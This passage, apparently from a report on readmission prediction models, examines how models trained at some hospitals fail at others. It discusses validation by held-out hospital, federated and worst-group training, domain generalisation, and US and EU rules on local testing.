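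Comparing hospitals with their peers helped safety-net hospitals, but most hospitals were still penalised. *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method* compared the old and new rules for 3,173 hospitals in fiscal year 2019. The new rule penalised 2,381 of them (75%), compared with 2,509 (79%) under the old one, and the reduction was largest among hospitals with the most poor patients. *Association of Medicaid Eligibility With Surgical Readmission Among Medicare Beneficiaries* cites findings that annual penalties fell by as much as $436,000 per hospital. Among the fifth of hospitals with the most patients on both Medicare and Medicaid, 14% no longer received a penalty. CMS's programme page still describes the comparison with peers.

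The case for including poverty is stronger when a model guides care than when it grades hospitals. Adding poverty to a grading model raises a hospital's expected readmission rate, which lowers the standard the hospital has to meet. If discharge nurses use the model, adding poverty raises a poor patient's score and can bring that patient more help. The peer groups don't help nurses in this way, because they leave each patient's predicted risk unchanged. A hospital that scores its own patients with CMS's published coefficients therefore still has a model that doesn't account for differences in income between patients with the same diagnoses.

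## Training on many hospitals at once

A hospital needs its own patients' outcomes to adjust a model, and a small hospital may have too few. Developers can prepare for this by training the model on data from several hospitals from the start. They can pool the records in one place, combine models that each hospital trained separately, or have the hospitals train one model together without exchanging records (federated learning). They can also change the training objective to favour patterns that hold at every hospital, or to improve the model most at the hospitals where it performs worst.

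### Pooling the records

Pooling fills gaps in each hospital's data. If one hospital treats almost nobody over 80 and another treats many, a model trained on both can learn older patients' risks from the second. Pooling helps less with outcome shift. In the earlier example of unrecorded hardship, a model trained on equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals would predict a 16% risk at both, which is too high for the hospital where the risk is 13% and too low for the one where it is 19%.

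Zhao, Yoo and Naqvi (2021), in *Early Prediction of Unplanned 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, pooled the 2016 records of 96,550 patients from 205 US hospitals, all clients of Cerner, a supplier of record systems. To make predictions early in a stay, their model used only information available within 24 hours of admission and the patient's history over the previous year. The best of six algorithms, a form of boosted trees, had an AUC of 0.753 in ten-fold cross-validation on the development patients and 0.742 on 5,000 other patients. On the same 5,000, HOSPITAL and LACE had AUCs of 0.688 and 0.675, although both use information available only at discharge.

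The pooled model's published scores imply that it caught about 59% of readmissions and flagged 22% of the other patients. Its published recall of 0.759 is not the share of readmissions it caught, because the published recall, specificity, precision and F1 score are consistent with one another only if each is an average over the patients who returned and those who did not. LACE, with a cut-off of 11, caught about 43% of readmissions and flagged 21% of the other patients, so the pooled model was still clearly better.

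### What a random split cannot show

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the two similar AUCs that their model generalises well, and that adult patients throughout the United States could benefit from it. Their test does not support this, because they drew the 5,000 validation patients at random from the same pool as the other 91,550 instead of holding out whole hospitals. On average, each hospital supplied about 24 validation patients and 447 development patients, so the model had already learned from nearly every hospital in the test.

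Suppose three hospitals each supply the same number of patients, with the same mix of recorded illnesses, but have different readmission rates. A model can't distinguish one patient's risk from another's within a hospital, but it can recognise the hospital, perhaps from the tests its doctors usually order. It therefore predicts each hospital's average rate:

| | Observed rate | Prediction after a random split | Prediction with this hospital held out |
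|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 8% | 8% | 17% |
| Hospital B | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| Hospital C | 22% | 22% | 10% |

After a random split, the model looks perfectly calibrated at all three hospitals. Its AUC across all the patients is 0.63, because patients who return are more likely to come from hospital C. Within any one hospital its AUC is 0.5, so it would not help a nurse choose which patients to call. When the developers hold out a hospital, the model has not learned that hospital's readmission rate and can only predict the average of the other two.

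The Cerner model's inputs included the hospital's census region and whether the area was rural. In a separate regression on the same data, the odds of readmission were 1.44 times as high for patients admitted to hospitals in the Northeast as for those in the Midwest. That would raise a 12% risk to about 16%. Nobody knows what causes this difference, so a new hospital in the Northeast can't tell whether it applies to its own patients.

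Random splits can also inflate results when synthetic patients are added to the data before it is split. Wang and Zhu describe a study of the 130-hospital diabetes dataset that reached an AUC of 0.974, when other studies usually get about 0.7. The researchers had added synthetic readmitted patients, each made by blending real ones. Wang and Zhu suggest that the dataset's fairly high share of readmissions, 11.2%, may explain the result. A more likely explanation is that the researchers added the synthetic patients before splitting the data, so near-copies of training patients ended up in the test set.

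### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Leave-one-hospital-out testing avoids these problems. With ten hospitals, the developers train ten models, each on nine hospitals, and test each model on the hospital left out. They must also make every other choice without that hospital's data, including how to fill in missing values, which settings to use and where to put the cut-off. Patients who visited more than one hospital should not appear in both the training and the test data.

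The result is ten AUCs and ten calibration checks, and the spread matters as much as the average. A hospital considering the model wants to know how badly it could perform there, and an average AUC of 0.70 could include a hospital at 0.55. Some of the spread will be due to chance. The 205 Cerner hospitals supplied an average of 471 patients each, about 55 of whom were readmitted. With so few readmissions, chance could move one hospital's AUC by about 0.08 in either direction. Developers with many small hospitals could hold them out in groups rather than one at a time. Holding out a whole census region would be an even harder test.

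One of the studies of social variables described earlier tested its models by leaving out one hospital at a time. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* reports the same kind of test outside readmission, for forecasts based on intensive-care data. A neural network performed 12.8% worse at the held-out hospital and a classical statistical method performed 7.9% worse, although the network was still the better of the two. Similarly, the more complex models usually lost more performance between Dresden and Boston.

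Even testing on a held-out hospital covers only hospitals like those in the collection. If they all use one supplier's software or belong to one health system, the held-out hospital will share practices with the others that an outside hospital would not share.

### Combining separately trained models

Hospitals that cannot share records can still share trained models and combine their predictions in an ensemble. The simplest ensemble averages the predictions. If three hospitals' models give a patient risks of 12%, 18% and 30%, the ensemble predicts 20%. A more elaborate method, stacking, trains another model to weight the predictions, which requires data from patients whose outcomes are known.

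Averaging the predictions of separately trained models can give the wrong risk for a group that only one hospital treats. Suppose patients over 80 have a 25% risk of readmission, and only one of the three hospitals treats any. Its model predicts 25% for them. The other two models were trained only on younger patients, so they predict 12%, the rate in that younger group. The average of the three predictions is about 16%. A model trained on the pooled records would have predicted 25%, because those records include the first hospital's older patients.

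Wang and Zhu cite readmission studies in support of ensembles, but by their account these studies were dealing with the shortage of readmitted patients in the data, which is a separate problem from locality. One study, with data from several hospitals in South Florida, used "localized sampling", which concentrates on patients who are hard to classify, regardless of where they live. Another combined several algorithms on 651,816 records from a national database.

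Ensembles of truly local models exist for other outcomes. Veeranki, Hayn and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms*, used records from eleven Austrian hospitals to predict delirium. Random forests suit this approach because a forest is a collection of decision trees that vote, so hospitals can combine their trees without exchanging patient records.

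### One round of federated learning

In federated learning, the hospitals build a single model step by step. A central server coordinates them, and one round of the usual method, federated averaging, goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains that model a little further on its own records.
3. Each hospital sends the new parameters back, but no records.
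4. The server averages the parameters, giving each hospital a weight in proportion to its number of patients.

If hospital $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ patients and returns parameters $w_k$, the new model is

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k.$$

In an invented example, two hospitals each train a logistic model on their own discharges. The model has two parameters, an intercept and the effect of each earlier emergency visit. Hospital A has 9,000 discharges and hospital B has 1,000, and each hospital's model predicts the right risks for its own patients.

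| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Intercept | −2.2 | −1.4 | −2.12 |
| Effect of each visit | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Risk with no visits | 10.0% | 19.8% | 10.7% |
| Risk with three visits | 26.9% | 25.0% | 26.7% |

The averaged model is almost the same as hospital A's. At hospital B, it predicts a 10.7% readmission risk for patients with no earlier visits, but almost 20% of them return. If B is a small safety-net hospital where people with little money avoid the emergency department, the model will miss many of the patients who need follow-up. More training rounds would not fix this, because hospital A has nine tenths of the weight in each one.

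Pooling the records would have much the same effect, because hospital A would supply nine tenths of the rows. Weighting the hospitals equally would not remove the error, since the intercept would be −1.8 and the predicted risk for a patient with no visits would be 14.2%, which is too high for A and too low for B. One set of parameters can fit both hospitals only if the records contain whatever makes the hospitals different. Otherwise, each hospital has to adjust the shared model to its own patients after joint training.

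Federated learning also makes some errors harder to find. Researchers traced the mismatch in emergency visits, described earlier, by comparing two hospitals' databases. In a federated project nobody sees all the records, so the hospitals have to agree on definitions beforehand and compare summaries of their data.

### Which hospitals gain from federated learning

The best evidence on which hospitals benefit comes from a study of COVID-19 deaths. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared federated models with local ones at 21 Brazilian hospitals, using data on 17,022 patients. Federated training raised AUC by an average of 6.0 points for a neural network, 5.3 for a random forest and only 0.2 for logistic regression. The large and statistically significant gains were concentrated in hospitals with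 fewer than 500 patients.

That agrees with the Dresden experiment, in which complex models needed far more local patients than simple ones before they no longer needed Boston's data. A small hospital that wants a complex model has the most to gain from training with other hospitals, but it also has the least influence on the resulting model, as the two-hospital example shows.

Results for other outcomes are similar. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* covers 22,234 people with HIV at six sites in five countries. The federated models predicted deaths, tuberculosis and cancers almost as well as models trained on pooled data, and substantially better than models trained at single sites. How much a site gained depended on its size and on how much the sites differed. In *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, federated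 models trained across two centres also matched models trained on pooled data and did better than models trained at one centre. These studies suggest that hospitals lose little accuracy when they train a shared model without pooling their records. They do not show how well a federated model works at a hospital that took no part in training it.

For 30-day readmission itself, *CITADEL* reports a much larger gain. Its federated model had an AUC of 0.866. The best of nine alternatives, a logistic regression, had 0.779, and a neural network trained on centralised data had 0.712. Federated learning is unlikely to explain this gain, because it usually does no better than training the same kind of model on all the data in one place. The federated model and the centralised neural network must have differed in some other way, such as their inputs or how the researchers tuned them.

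The alternatives were also weak. They were right 77% to 81% of the time, but about 20% of the patients were readmitted, so predicting that nobody would return would have been right about 80% of the time. According to the system's full title, its learning is "temporally-partitioned". If the partitions are periods of time and not hospitals, the result has little bearing on locality.

### Training for the worst-off hospital

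Ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients, which is why large hospitals dominate. Worst-group training instead minimises the error of whichever group has the highest. If $\ell_k(\theta)$ is the average error at hospital $k$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \max_k \ell_k(\theta).$$

In practice, the algorithm gives each hospital a weight $\lambda_k$ and alternates between two steps. It increases the weights of the hospitals with the largest errors,

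$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \frac{\lambda_k\,e^{\eta \ell_k}}{\sum_j \lambda_j\,e^{\eta \ell_j}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed, and then changes the model to reduce the weighted error $\sum_k \lambda_k \ell_k$. A small hospital can therefore count for more than a large one.

The error is hard to measure. The usual measure, cross-entropy loss, is $-\ln p$ for a patient who returns and $-\ln(1-p)$ for one who does not, where $p$ is the predicted risk. In the hardship example, if the model predicts 16% at both hospitals, its average loss is 0.39 where 13% of patients return and 0.49 where 19% do. Correct predictions of 13% and 19% would barely reduce these losses. The second hospital's loss is higher mainly because outcomes are harder to predict where readmission is more common.

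Worst-group training would still favor the second hospital, giving it about 99% of the weight after 50 steps with $\eta = 1$ and equal starting weights. The model would eventually predict 19% at both hospitals, which would eliminate the second hospital's error but raise the first's from 3 points to 6. Subtracting the part of each hospital's loss that comes from its readmission rate alone would bring the prediction back to about 16%.

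Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested five versions of worst-group training, including one with this correction. They also tried training a separate model for each group, drawing equal numbers from every group during training, and choosing the model with the best result for its worst group. Using data from 212,140 Stanford patients, they compared all of these with ordinary training for predicting 30-day readmission, death in hospital and stays of at least a week. The groups were defined by race and ethnicity, sex or age.

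For predicting readmission, none of the alternatives improved on ordinary training. For predicting death, a few did better in some respects, such as calibration for Black patients when training drew equally from every group, but no method helped consistently. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping a group may require more data about it, or better measurements, instead of a different way of training on the same records.

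The study doesn't directly test worst-group training as a remedy for locality bias, because its groups were not hospitals. All the patients used one health system, and they may have differed less than patients from two catchments would. The researchers also note that large datasets and flexible models could hide benefits that would appear with less data. Some groups were also small. The test set would have included only about 120 readmissions of Black patients, too few to reveal a modest improvement.

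### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

Domain generalisation methods are meant to produce models that work at hospitals outside the training data. They treat each hospital, or other source of data, as a domain and look for patterns that are the same in all of them. Heart rate had much the same effect in Dresden and Boston but albumin did not, so a model that used heart rate and ignored albumin would have a better chance of working in a third city.

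The methods differ in what they try to keep the same. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a summary of the patient's record, $\Phi(x)$, for which one prediction rule is the best at every training hospital. Ideally,

$$p_k(y \mid \Phi(x)) \text{ is the same for every hospital } k.$$

Risk extrapolation (VREx) penalizes differences in the model's error between hospitals. Other methods make the model's internal summaries of patients similar across hospitals. CORAL and MMD match the summaries' statistics, and DANN trains the model to produce summaries that a second network can't use to identify a patient's hospital.

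Making the summaries look alike can remove useful information. If 30% of patients are frail at one hospital and 50% at another, summaries that include frailty will differ between the two. To make the hospitals indistinguishable, the model would have to blur the difference between frail patients and others, although frailty may be one of the best predictors of readmission. None of these methods can detect a quirk that all the training hospitals share.

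### TableShift's readmission test

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks, one of them readmission among diabetes patients. They trained on patients who came to hospital through 20 routes, such as a doctor's referral or a transfer, and tested on patients who came through the emergency room. The table shows how often some of the methods were right:

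| Method | New patients from the training routes | Emergency room patients |
|---|---|---|
| NODE (a tree-like neural network) | 65.9% | 62.4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 65.9% | 61.8% |
| Ordinary neural network | 64.8% | 61.2% |
| Worst-group training | 63.9% | 60.0% |
| CORAL | 62.2% | 57.1% |
| MixUp (blends patients from different domains) | 58.9% | 56.7% |
| IRM | 59.5% | 55.0% |
| DANN | 58.4% | 50.6% |
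| VREx | 58.4% | 50.6% |

The three methods at the top, which make no special provision for new domains, did best on both sets of patients. Worst-group training used the same kind of network as ordinary training but was slightly less accurate. DANN and VREx had exactly the same accuracy as a model that always predicts "no readmission", so they probably learned nothing useful.

A small loss of accuracy can be misleading. MixUp lost 2.2 points on emergency patients and CatBoost lost 4.1, but MixUp was less accurate to begin with. Across their tasks, Gardner and colleagues found that methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap by doing worse on familiar patients rather than better on new ones. Models that were more accurate on familiar patients also tended to be more accurate on new ones.

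The training and test patients in this task differ by route of admission, not by place, so the same hospitals could have patients in both sets. Gardner and colleagues describe the outcome as readmission within 30 days, but 42% of the patients from the training routes and 49% of the emergency patients count as readmitted. The 30-day rate in this dataset is about 11%, so the outcome probably includes much later readmissions.

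The benchmark can't measure how often a change of hospital lowers a model's accuracy, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks in which good models lost accuracy. When they split a sepsis dataset by hospital, they found no loss, so they split it by length of stay instead.

### Reported gains for readmission

Many hospitals cannot develop a readmission model from their own data, so Abdel Hai, Weiner and colleagues used domain generalisation to predict readmission for patients with diabetes in *Domain generalization for enhanced predictions of hospital readmission on unseen domains*. Lu and Xu (2026) cite that work in *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* to support using such methods across hospitals and populations.

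Lu and Xu used the diabetes dataset from 130 hospitals but held out racial groups, not hospitals. They trained a model on patients of one race and tested it on the other three. Their method generates synthetic patients to balance the training data, then separates each patient's record into factors meant to be stable across groups and factors that vary. It predicts from the stable factors. Lu and Xu call these "causal-invariant" but acknowledge that the method does not identify actual causes.

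The gain depends heavily on the comparison. Against five published domain generalisation methods, it looks enormous, often 15 to 20 points of AUC. But nearly all of those methods' AUCs were below 0.5, and some were as low as 0.34. Reversing such a model's predictions would make it better than guessing, so the published methods were probably set up wrongly or badly suited to the data. Compared with Lu and Xu's own basic model, the average gain was about 2 points:

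| Training group | AUC, basic model | AUC, full method |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 0.627 to 0.685 | 0.631 to 0.711 |
| White patients | 0.627 to 0.662 | 0.647 to 0.723 |
| Hispanic patients | 0.583 to 0.593 | 0.589 to 0.641 |
| Asian patients | 0.529 to 0.557 | 0.536 to 0.575 |

Two of the three largest gains were in tests on Asian patients. The dataset has only 641 Asian patients, with about 70 readmissions among them, so chance could move an AUC by about 7 points in either direction. The paper's margins of error are much narrower because they reflect only the variation between repeated training runs, not the uncertainty from the small number of test patients.

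The method also seems to make predictions fairer, since it reduced the racial gap in the share of patients marked high risk from about 21 percentage points to 7. Part of this reduction may come from marking fewer patients overall. Accuracy rose sharply, in one case from 43% to 84%, while the AUC hardly changed, as happens when a model that marked far too many patients starts to mark fewer. Even the highest accuracy, 87.6%, was below the roughly 89% that a model would get by predicting that no patient will be readmitted.

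Other researchers question whether hospitals are the right domains, since patients within one hospital differ greatly in age, illness and treatment. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a method that instead groups patients using medical hierarchies, in which specific conditions belong to broader ones. The method merges similar conditions and revises the groups during training. This could help when hospitals differ mainly in the illnesses they treat, but it is less likely to help when they differ in how staff record an illness or in what care is available after discharge.

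### Who is still missing from the large collections

Health Facts, the Cerner database behind the 205-hospital model, contains records from 782 hospitals and clinics between 2000 and 2016. Despite its size, it is not necessarily representative, because it leaves out hospitals that bought their software elsewhere or did not take part. It also misses any readmissions to those hospitals.

Zhao and colleagues also removed every patient with missing demographic information. This left an average of 471 patients per hospital over a year, which seems low even though they counted each patient only once. If some hospitals record race or insurance less carefully, this rule will have excluded a larger share of their patients. People whose details are hardest to collect, such as those who arrive unconscious or speak no English, may be missing too.

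Of the patients who remained, 72% were white and 20% were Black. Everyone else was grouped as "other", so the model could not learn any difference between Asian and Native American patients, and nobody could check how well it worked for either group. Like any collection of hospital records, the dataset contains nothing about people who needed a hospital bed but did not get one.

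## What rules and reporting guidelines require

As of December 2026, no general federal rule in the United States requires a hospital to test a readmission model on its own patients before using it. The European Union will require developers of high-risk AI systems to use data suited to the place where the system will be used, but not before December 2027. Some readmission models will probably not count as high-risk. Most specific advice on local testing is in voluntary guidelines.

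### The American label and its removal

The US rule that came closest to addressing locality bias required disclosure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for medical record software. Participation is voluntary for developers, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

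Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives a readmission risk score as an example of such a tool. The attributes include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on and how its developer validated it. Two directly concern locality: how well the training data represent different demographic groups, and how relevant they are to the setting where hospitals will use the tool.

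The rule required disclosure but did not require good results. A developer that had never tested its model at an outside hospital could mark the information on outside testing as unavailable and keep its certification.

The requirement also left out many models. The definition of a predictive tool covers any technology that derives relationships from training data and uses them to make a prediction, which includes LACE. But the requirement applied only to tools that the software developer itself supplied. CM Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) explains that another party's tool was exempt even if its results reached staff through certified software. Epic's readmission model would therefore need a label when Epic supplied it, while a model that a hospital built for itself, such as NYUTron, would not.

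ONC has now abolished the label. Its HTI-5 rule was published on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to the Government Accountability Office's review *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC originally proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule removes only 14, but it still drops the label. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers also no longer have to manage their tools' risks or keep the published information up to date.

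Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility at the proposal stage. Nonalgorithmic lists the reasons ONC gave for the final rule: clinicians rarely opened the labels, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal anti-discrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the label's real readers were the hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams.

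The commenters have the stronger argument. A nurse discharging a patient has little use for a description of the training data, but a committee choosing between two models needs one. The committee can still ask for the same facts in its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, though a small hospital may struggle to get a large supplier to agree. ONC's last reason holds only if the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule cover readmission models.

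### Is a readmission score a medical device?

The FDA reviews medical devices, and some software counts as a device. In 2016, Congress exempted decision support software that meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information about the patient, support a health professional's decisions, and let the professional review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on the software. A separate exemption in the same law covers administrative software, including programs that analyse past insurance claims to predict future use of services, and might cover a readmission model built on claims.

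The FDA has become more lenient about risk scores. In its 2022 guidance, it stated that any software giving a risk score for a specific disease failed the third condition. It deleted that statement in January 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* summarises an example from the new guidance in which software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from established clinical data can be exempt from regulation, but counts as a device if it uses unvalidated inputs or predicts imminent events.

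By these standards, LACE and HOSPITAL are probably not devices. Both use established clinical data, and a nurse can check the sum by hand. A language model that reads clinical notes is harder to classify, because nobody can easily trace how it derived a patient's risk from the notes. It is also unclear whether a readmission within 30 days is "imminent". No federal reviewer asks where the training patients came from if a model is outside the FDA's authority.

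### Race is covered and income is not

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025). The list does not include income.

A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the prohibition on discrimination to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers both automated and non-automated tools, including a LACE score added up on paper. Any provider that receives Medicare payments has to comply, which means nearly every hospital (DLA Piper, 2024). The regulation is still in the federal code.

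Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* describes these as duties of the hospital or insurer that uses the tool, so a hospital can't leave them to the supplier.

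A hospital's duty to investigate a model depends on the model's inputs, not its errors. CMS's readmission model uses age, so a hospital that scores patients with it has to examine it. LACE doesn't use race, sex or age, so a hospital might reasonably conclude that it need not examine LACE, even though a model can work worse for one racial group without using race. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a model, but a hospital that never compares the model's errors by race won't find the problem. Enforcement is also less likely than it was in 2024, because an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to rules against unintended disparities, the kind that locality bias produces.

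The rule covers income only indirectly. Poor patients are more likely to be Black or disabled, so a hospital that checks its model's errors by race and disability may find some of the errors that affect poor patients. But if a model from a rich suburb underestimates risk at a rural hospital where nearly everyone is white and poor, a comparison by race would not reveal the problem, and the rule does not require the hospital to compare errors by income.

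### Europe's rule on matching data to place

Of the laws discussed here, only the EU's AI Act requires a system's data to account for where the system will be used. Under Article 10(4), the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system must take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which it will be used. Article 10(3) adds that the data must be "sufficiently representative" and have statistical properties suited to the people it will be used on.

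The binding text of Article 10 is looser than the summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 10* page. The summary describes datasets that "reflect" the local setting, but the binding text only requires developers to take the setting into account "to the extent required by the intended purpose". Article 10(3) also lets developers meet the standard with a combination of datasets. A developer could pool records from 200 hospitals and argue that the whole collection is representative, even if it contains few patients like those of the hospital that buys the model. Neither paragraph specifies a sample size or a minimum accuracy.

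A developer who took Article 10(4) seriously when selling a readmission model trained in Boston to a hospital in Dresden would have to look for differences in the two hospitals' record-keeping, such as in their oxygen values. The developer would also need outcomes from Dresden to detect any outcome shift.

A readmission model can become high-risk in two ways:

- **As a medical device.** EU law counts software as a device if its maker intends it for purposes such as the diagnosis, prediction or prognosis of disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from an outside body, and that makes it high-risk under the AI Act. A model that helps doctors decide when a patient is well enough to leave would probably qualify. One that only helps managers plan follow-up calls might not.
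- **Through the Act's own list of sensitive uses.** The list includes emergency patient triage and decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. Predicting readmission is not emergency triage. A public hospital that used the score to decide who could enter a home-care programme might come under eligibility.

An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus has delayed the deadlines. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A European hospital that buys a readmission model today therefore can't yet rely on Article 10.

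Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to developers, so a hospital that builds its own high-risk model takes on the developer's duties. A hospital that buys a model has narrower duties, such as monitoring it and ensuring that input data under the hospital's control are relevant and representative. The Omnibus may make it easier to compare a model's errors by ethnicity, which requires knowing patients' ethnicity, because it widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

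### What the voluntary standards ask

Voluntary standards go into more detail than any of these laws. TRIPOD+AI, by Collins, Moons, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), is a 27-item checklist for researchers reporting studies of prediction models. PROBAST+AI, by Moons, Damen, Kaul and colleagues (2025), gives people who judge those studies 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. STANDING Together, by Alderman, Palmer, Laws and colleagues (2025), has 29 recommendations for people who compile or use health datasets. The Joint Commission, the largest US hospital accreditor, issued guidance for hospitals in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group.

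| | Place | Population |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Number and location of the hospitals; differences in setting between development and test data | How representative the data are; results for key subgroups |
| PROBAST+AI | Whether the data sources and setting suit the model's intended use | Whether the participants match the intended patients |
| STANDING Together | Where the data came from, and how and why somebody collected them | Which groups are missing, and which are at risk of worse results |
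| Joint Commission guidance | Whether anyone has validated the tool for the hospital's own setting | Whether the developer's data and bias tests reflect the hospital's patients |

TRIPOD+AI would have helped readers of several readmission studies. Rahman and colleagues, for example, did not name the four hospitals in their ClinicLLM study. But TRIPOD+AI only covers reporting, so a paper about a model that was trained at one hospital and fails everywhere else can satisfy every item, as long as it describes the model fully.

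PROBAST+AI goes further because it separates the quality of a study from its relevance to a particular use. A reviewer might find little wrong with how van Walraven and colleagues derived LACE and still have serious concerns about using it for nursing-home residents, whom they left out. Judging relevance is close to asking whether a model will have locality bias, but the reviewer needs information about the target hospital's patients to answer.

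Researchers have often not followed such checklists fully. Andaur Navarro, Damen, Takada and colleagues (2022) checked 152 studies of machine learning prediction models against the original TRIPOD checklist and found that the median study reported about 39% of the required items. The studies were published in 2018 and 2019, before the AI version existed, so reporting may have improved since.

Of the four, only the Joint Commission's guidance is written for hospitals that use a model. It advises them to ask suppliers how a tool was tested and to monitor it afterwards in proportion to the risk. Hospitals do not need to follow the guidance to keep their accreditation.

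### How many hospitals test their models

The best evidence on what hospitals do in practice comes from American Hospital Association surveys. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from the supplier of their record system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias.

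Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built the models themselves. Hospitals with little money that bought a model from elsewhere were therefore the least likely to test it, and they are also the hospitals where locality bias is most likely.

An ONC brief on the 2024 survey reports higher figures: 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy, and 74% for bias. Some of the increase may be real progress, since the labelling rule was about to take effect and hospitals were paying more attention to AI. But both surveys rely on hospitals' own accounts, and a hospital could answer yes after comparing a few weeks of predictions with outcomes, or after testing its sepsis alert but not its readmission score. The brief also reports that 86% of hospitals in a larger system used predictive AI, compared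 with 37% of independent ones.

### Who should pay for local testing

Youssef, Pencina, Thakur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nature Medicine* that repeated local validation should replace the usual external validation, because success at one outside hospital is weak evidence of success at the next. The main objection is that requiring this would burden poor hospitals most.

Much of the work of testing a readmission model is the same whatever the hospital's size. Someone has to extract the data, check the definitions and analyse the results, and a rural hospital may employ nobody who can. Small hospitals also need longer to collect enough data. Checking calibration takes about 3,400 discharges, which a hospital with 2,000 a month could collect in under two months, while one with 100 a month would need nearly three years. If the law required the test, a small hospital might give up on the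 model and go back to a cruder way of choosing patients for follow-up.

Supporters of local testing can reply that an exemption would leave models untested where they are most likely to be wrong. Developers mostly train on data from large and academic hospitals, so safety-net and rural hospitals resemble those in the training data less than rich hospitals do. Their patients would be affected by errors that a local test could have caught.

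That reply is right about the risk, but it doesn't give the hospital an analyst. A more practical option is for the supplier to run the test on each customer's records, since it already knows the software and can spread the cost over many hospitals. But a supplier testing its own product has a reason to present the results favorably, so the hospital or an outside body should see the raw figures. Epic released free validation software in 2024 that removes some of the programming, though the hospital must still interpret the output. Small hospitals with similar patients could also combine their results, but the combined figures might hide a problem at one of them.

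Regulators can also require less of hospitals with fewer resources. When the health department issued the anti-discrimination rule, it explained that what counts as a reasonable effort depends partly on a hospital's size and resources. For a small hospital, a sensible minimum would be to compare the average predicted risk with the actual readmission rate among its last 500 discharges. This comparison requires a spreadsheet and records the hospital already has. It would miss most differences between groups, but it would catch an error as large as the one the published CMS coefficients seem to have produced in Florida.
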